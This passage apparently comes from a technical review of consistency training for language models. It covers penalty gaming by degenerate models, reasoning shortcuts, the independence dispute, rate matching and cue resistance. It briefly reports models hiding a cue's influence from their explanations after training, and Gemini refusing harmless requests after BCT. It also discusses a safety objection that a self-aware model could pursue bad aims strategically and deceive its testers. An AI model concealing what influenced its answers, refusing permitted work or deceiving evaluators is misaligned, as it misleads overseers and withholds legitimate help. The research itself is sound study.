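A model can lower a consistency penalty by making the compared outputs agree, without reasoning any better. The next table shows three penalties for four useless models. A is "an albatross is a bird", B is "an albatross is an animal", and the last column compares the answers to two wordings of one question.

| Model | Negation: (P(A) + P(not A) − 1)² | Implication: max(0, P(A) − P(B)) | Rewording |
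|---|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" to everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives everything 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denies A, affirms "not A" and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the same activations for every prompt, read as 0.7 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third models pass all three tests, and the other two fail only on negation.

Training on pairs of statements that need opposite answers guards against a model giving one answer to everything. In Calanzone and colleagues' experiments, adding the negation rule to the training largely stopped Llama-2 from giving a statement and its negation the same answer.

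A model's preference for one answer can also inflate its score. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models to resist cues such as "I believe the answer is B". One method, rate matching, used reinforcement learning to make a model give the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue. After this training, Gemma 2 2B answered D to 54% of questions that contained no cue. A model that leans toward D will resist cues for A, B and C whatever else it has learned. The researchers therefore used a stricter measure, which treated every wrong answer as following the cue and excluded questions whose correct answer was the model's favorite letter. By this measure, training had removed only 18% of cue following when the cue came just after the answer options.

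Hedging is harder to prevent. Semantic loss and Burns and colleagues' confidence term both discourage it, but they also penalize a model that is unsure for good reason. Pres and colleagues describe the same problem in written answers, where a model can be so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They propose either training for consistency alongside a loss that rewards helpful and specific answers, or training for consistency afterward while limiting how far the model drifts from its original behavior. Liao and colleagues partly tested the second idea by using a drift penalty, and their trained judge still gave all three verdicts.

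A model can satisfy every implication that starts from "an albatross is a bird" by denying that premise. Calanzone and colleagues guarded against this with labeled premises, and Macaw-Large's high accuracy on facts shows that it wasn't rejecting true premises wholesale. A comparison with unlabeled implications would show how much the labels contributed.

Finally, a network can collapse, giving every prompt the same activations so that the distance between them is zero. ACT guards against this by using a fixed target, the original model's clean activations. These differ from prompt to prompt, so a collapsed network would have a large loss. Irpan and colleagues' models mostly kept their MMLU accuracy, which suggests that the safeguard works. Africa and Mani's ACT models, whose target apparently moved, were barely more accurate than guessing. That looks like collapse, but their BCT models did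 just as badly with no penalty on activations. Another safeguard, which ACT doesn't use, would be to push apart the activations of prompts that need different answers.

### Wrong concepts that satisfy every rule

A network can also satisfy the rules and give correct answers while misreading its input. Many systems that combine neural networks with logic first extract intermediate facts, called concepts, from the input and then apply rules to them to get an answer. The training data usually label only the answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyzes reasoning shortcuts, in which such a system answers accurately using concepts that don't mean what their names suggest.

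*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), gives a small example. A network learns from two pairs of handwritten digits, each labelled only with its sum.

| Digits in the images | Correct reading | Shortcut reading | Required sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 4 + 5 | 3 + 6 | 9 |
| 3 and 2 | 3 + 2 | 1 + 4 | 5 |

The shortcut misreads all four digits, but every sum is right. If the network is certain of its readings, the semantic loss is zero for both the shortcut and the correct readings, so training on it does not favor the correct ones.

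Two more examples remove the shortcut. One requires two 5s to add up to 10, so the network has to read that digit as 5. The first pair then determines how the network reads the 4. The other example requires 5 and 3 to add up to 8, which determines how it reads the 3 and, in turn, the 2.

For other rules, no amount of data can rule out a shortcut. Suppose the answer is 1 when two handwritten bits differ and 0 when they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the right answer on every example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind, where exchanging two concepts leaves every constraint satisfied.

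Marconato and colleagues also report a condition, which they credit to Wang and colleagues, for networks that read each item separately and in the same way. If pairing each item with itself gives a different answer for each item, then driving the errors in the answers to zero also drives the errors in the concepts to zero. Addition meets this condition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 are all different. The rule about matching bits doesn't, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

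A shortcut becomes harmful when the rules change. A self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights can label pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. But if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, it will drive on with a pedestrian in front of it, because it has labeled the pedestrian as a red light.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, which is expensive. Another is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts, so that a misreading that works for one task fails on another. Researchers have tested such remedies, but *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) points out limits to two of them: labeling concepts and requiring the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts. The overview concludes that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that avoids substantial labeling.

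Language models trained with semantic loss on labeled facts are less prone to this problem, because the labels apply directly to the statements in the rules. The problem returns when most statements have no label. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, can reach zero loss by detecting an arbitrary feature.

### The dispute over independence

Semantic loss multiplies the probabilities of separate statements as if they were independent. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken et al., 2024) argues that this makes networks overconfident.

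Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. Suppose a blurred image shows that exactly one lamp is on, but not which. The correct belief gives "only red" and "only green" a probability of 0.5 each, so it always obeys the rule. But a network that outputs a separate probability for each lamp can only output 0.5 for both. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.25 that both lamps are on, so the rule holds with probability 0.75 and the loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29.

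With probabilities r and g for the two lamps, the loss is −ln(1 − rg), which is zero only if r or g is zero. Training therefore pushes the network toward certainty that one particular lamp is off, without any evidence about which. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, for every rule, a network that treats statements as independent can minimize the loss only by becoming certain about enough of them to guarantee the rule alone. They also prove that the best solutions are usually disconnected from one another, which makes training harder. A network that gives a probability to every combination of statements avoids both problems, but it is practical only for small sets of statements.

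Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) reply in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that this analysis uses a truncated loss, which covers only examples that obey the rule. The original semantic loss also covers examples labeled as violations. They tested the difference with images of handwritten digits, where a 1 meant a lamp was on and a 0 meant off. They trained two networks, one per lamp, using only labels for whether each pair of images obeyed the rule.

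When the training data included violations, the networks learned to read both lamps almost perfectly. Without violations, they always predicted that both lamps were off, even when both were on. A third network, which assigned a probability to each of the four combinations, did worse than the independent pair even with violations in the data. It predicted the same one of the three permitted combinations for every image that obeyed the rule.

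The violations solve the problem here because they determine the concepts. The rule is broken only when both lamps are on, so a violation shows what "on" looks like for each lamp. Images with one lamp on then show what "off" looks like. Many other rules can be broken in several ways, so a violation of one would reveal less.

The experiment also used clear images, so the networks had nothing to be unsure about once they had learned to read the lamps. It shows that independent networks can find the right answer when the data determine it, but the original complaint was about cases where the data leave the answer open. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), the original team's reply, proves that an independent model can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts. Such a model therefore can't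 represent that several readings fit the data, or detect that it may have learned a shortcut. The two results are compatible because the experiment tested whether independent networks can learn the right answer, while the proof is about whether they can express uncertainty.

The same issue affects a language model that answers related questions in separate prompts. If it gives a probability of 0.5 to "the coin will land heads" and 0.5 to "the coin will not land heads", its beliefs are coherent. Semantic loss still penalizes it by 0.69 and pushes it toward a confident guess. The squared negation gap is zero in this case, so this simpler penalty is safer for questions that are really uncertain.

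### Matching rates instead of responses

Training may hide a fault from the measure instead of removing it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes rate matching to address this concern. Rate matching constrains only how often a chosen behavior occurs. BCT and ACT constrain a model's whole response or its activations, so they also affect whether the model mentions a cue that influenced it.

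The method works as follows:

1. Sample 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one.
2. Record for each response whether it shows the behavior, such as giving the answer the cue suggests. Write T = 1 if it does and T = 0 if it doesn't.
3. Calculate the rate of the behavior for the wrapped prompt, p, and for the clean prompt, p₀.
4. Give each response to the wrapped prompt the reward −(p − p₀)(T − p).
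5. Train the model on these rewards with GRPO.

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it. With the cue, a response that gives the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Training therefore lowers the rate with the cue. If that rate fell below 5%, the signs would reverse and training would raise it. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero.

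Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B on one type of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on that type and five others. BCT reduced the effect of the trained type more than rate matching did. On the other five, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only rate matching had a significant average benefit on GPT OSS.

The researchers also looked at cases in which adding a cue changed a model's answer to the one the cue suggested. After BCT, the models mentioned the cue much less often in these cases. After rate matching, they mentioned cues of the five untrained types about as often as before, or more often. GPT OSS mentioned cues of the trained type less often, so rate matching doesn't fully prevent the problem. Some of these answers may have changed by chance, because the researchers compared only one response with the cue and one without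 it.

Rate matching needs few questions but many responses. In this experiment it used 64 questions with 256 responses each, for a total of 16,384 responses of up to 20,480 tokens. BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a significant effect, but only one response for each.

Equal rates don't prove good reasoning either, because a model that answers D to everything has the same rates with and without a cue. Gemma's preference for D in Gupta and colleagues' study was a milder form of this. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that keeps the rates without a cue near their starting values, which should discourage this behavior, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

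### Losing context that should matter

A model trained to ignore cues also loses the benefit of correct ones. Gupta and colleagues measured this loss for BCT, ACT, attention consistency training and rate matching, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, then added a cue naming either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of the questions. After training, they followed both far less. The drop for correct cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

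In a broader test, the researchers called a method selective if correct cues lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones. No method met this threshold. Correct cues lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones, except with BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because BCT barely reduced the influence of wrong cues.

Using the correct answers to choose the training targets didn't solve the problem. One variant of BCT kept the model's clean answer when that answer was right, corrected a wrong clean answer when the cue was right, and dropped the remaining examples. On Gemma, correct cues still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones (a ratio of 1.06), and the method as a whole became weaker.

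Whether this loss is a fault depends on how reliable the cues are. In training, they named a wrong answer on 80% of the questions. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the cues were worse than random and it made sense to ignore them. The loss matters when users have information the model lacks, as a doctor often will about a patient. Gupta and colleagues point to a possible solution in a study by Qian Wang and colleagues, where cues were right half the time and the model was rewarded for correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. The resulting models still performed well when the cue was right. However, this approach needs labeled answers, and one of the main attractions of consistency training is that it works without them.

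The models also resisted cues in a narrower range of cases than the usual tests suggest. In training, every cue came before the question. When the researchers moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention consistency training reduced how often the models followed wrong cues by less than a tenth. Using cues in several positions during BCT made it work for cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama this halved its effect when the cue came first.

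The training weakened the influence of cues, but the part of the network that carries them to the answer also remained in use. When Gupta and colleagues reset a few attention heads to the values they take without the cue, they corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads.

### The cost of rules and computation

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of statements. A thousand statements form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Checking pairs isn't enough, because "it is a bird", "if it is a bird, it can fly" and "it can't fly" are compatible two at a time but not all together. Deciding whether a large set of logical sentences can all be true is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. Semantic loss is even harder to compute. Circuits make it practical for some rules,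 and Marconato and colleagues note that developers can discard the circuit after training, so it adds no computation when people use the model.

A penalty also needs correct rules. Suppose someone trains a model on penguins with the false rule "if it is a bird, it can fly". The labels correctly say that a penguin is a bird and that it can't fly. Let x and y be the probabilities the model gives to these two correct labels. The only combination the rule forbids has probability xy, so the total loss is

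−ln x − ln y − λ ln(1 − xy)

The first two terms equal −ln(xy), so the loss depends only on the product xy. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at xy = 1/(1 + λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Best value of xy | Answers to the two questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | both correct and certain |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | both correct |
| 1 | 0.50 | a wrong answer becomes possible |
| 3 | 0.25 | at best, both probabilities are 0.5 |
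| 9 | 0.10 | at least one is wrong |

Both correct answers have a probability above 0.5 when λ is below 1, and at least one must be below 0.5 when λ is above 3. Between those values, the outcome depends on how training divides the reduction in probability between the two answers. If the rule were correct, the labels would satisfy it, and all the loss terms could reach zero together at any λ. A fall in accuracy as λ rises may therefore mean that some rules or labels are wrong, but it can also mean that the network is giving less confident answers or can't fit everything at once.

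The faulty formulas in Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments showed how much harm a bad rule can do. Methods that use pairs of prompts have the same weakness, because someone must decide that the difference between the prompts is irrelevant.

Most experiments compare one penalty weight with no penalty, so they don't show where accuracy starts to fall. Two studies of resistance to cues found only modest changes in accuracy:

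- In Gupta and colleagues' study, accuracy on questions without cues fell by at most 5 percentage points for every method.
- Imran and colleagues found no clear change on very hard exam questions. Llama went from 13% to 18% with rate matching and to 16% with BCT, while GPT OSS went from 11% to 10% and 14%. All of these differences were within sampling error.

Some costs don't show up in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, such as the rise in Llama-2's perplexity after training on logical rules and Gemini's refusals of harmless requests after BCT.

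### Should a model be fully consistent?

Pres and colleagues make a general case for training on consistency. Developers have used most of the easily obtained text, yet sycophancy and factual contradictions persist in the largest models, so more data of the same kind may not remove them. A consistency objective gets new training signal from relations between inputs, often without needing the correct answers. It could also cover a model's statements about itself. If a model's stated accuracy on math questions is 70%, it should answer about 70% of them correctly. A model whose explanations predict its behavior would also be easier to audit.

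One objection they consider is that the method only moves the difficulty from specifying good answers to specifying the right relations. They reply that it is easier to judge whether two answers agree than to write a good answer, and that language models can do the judging. This is plausible for short answers but doubtful for long ones, because the judges that Wang and colleagues tested on contradictions within responses often disagreed with human labels.

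A consistency penalty could also make a model rigid where it should respond to context. Pres and colleagues call this an open empirical question, and the results on correct cues suggest the concern is justified. They would accept some loss of accuracy in high-stakes uses if the model could explain its behavior reliably. They also acknowledge that larger models and more data have often outperformed hand-designed structure. They respond that earlier attempts built the structure into the network, whereas their proposal puts it in the training objective.

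The last objection concerns safety. To behave consistently across many situations, a model might develop a stable representation of itself, including how developers train and test it, which could help it pursue bad aims strategically. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully should be easier to oversee, but they concede that consistency alone doesn't guarantee honesty, and they want developers to keep testing for deception. They aim to remove particular kinds of contradiction that cause known failures, rather than to make models perfectly consistent.

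The preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, also gives a philosophical reason to stop short of perfect consistency. A writer has checked every claim in a long book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. The claims and the admission can't all be true, yet each belief seems reasonable, and the writer would be less rational for dropping the admission.

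Graded probabilities remove much of the tension. Suppose a book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the probability of at least one mistake is about 0.95. These probabilities are consistent with each other. The conflict appears only when the author turns them into yes-or-no beliefs, for example by accepting everything above 0.9. The author then accepts all 300 claims and also accepts that at least one of them is false.

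The same reasoning separates excusable contradictions from inexcusable ones. If n statements can't all be true, at least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. At least one statement therefore has at most a 1 − 1/n probability of being true.

| Statements that can't all be true | Highest probability they can all have |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
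| 301 | 0.997 |

A model can't reasonably be confident of both a statement and its negation, but it can reasonably be confident of each of 301 statements that can't all be true. Penalties on small groups of statements therefore target real errors, while requiring thousands of yes-or-no answers to be consistent could force a model to deny something well supported or to claim that it never makes mistakes. Semantic loss makes the second outcome more likely if the rule is that all 300 claims are true. For the careful author's probabilities, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3, and training would reduce it by pushing the probability of every claim toward 1.

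Probabilities don't remove the paradox entirely, because people and chatbots often have to assert things without qualification. An author can't attach a probability to every sentence, and a user who asks whether an albatross is a bird wants a yes or a no. Some philosophers conclude that a person with enough outright beliefs can be rational even if those beliefs are inconsistent. Others conclude that the author shouldn't fully believe every claim in the book.
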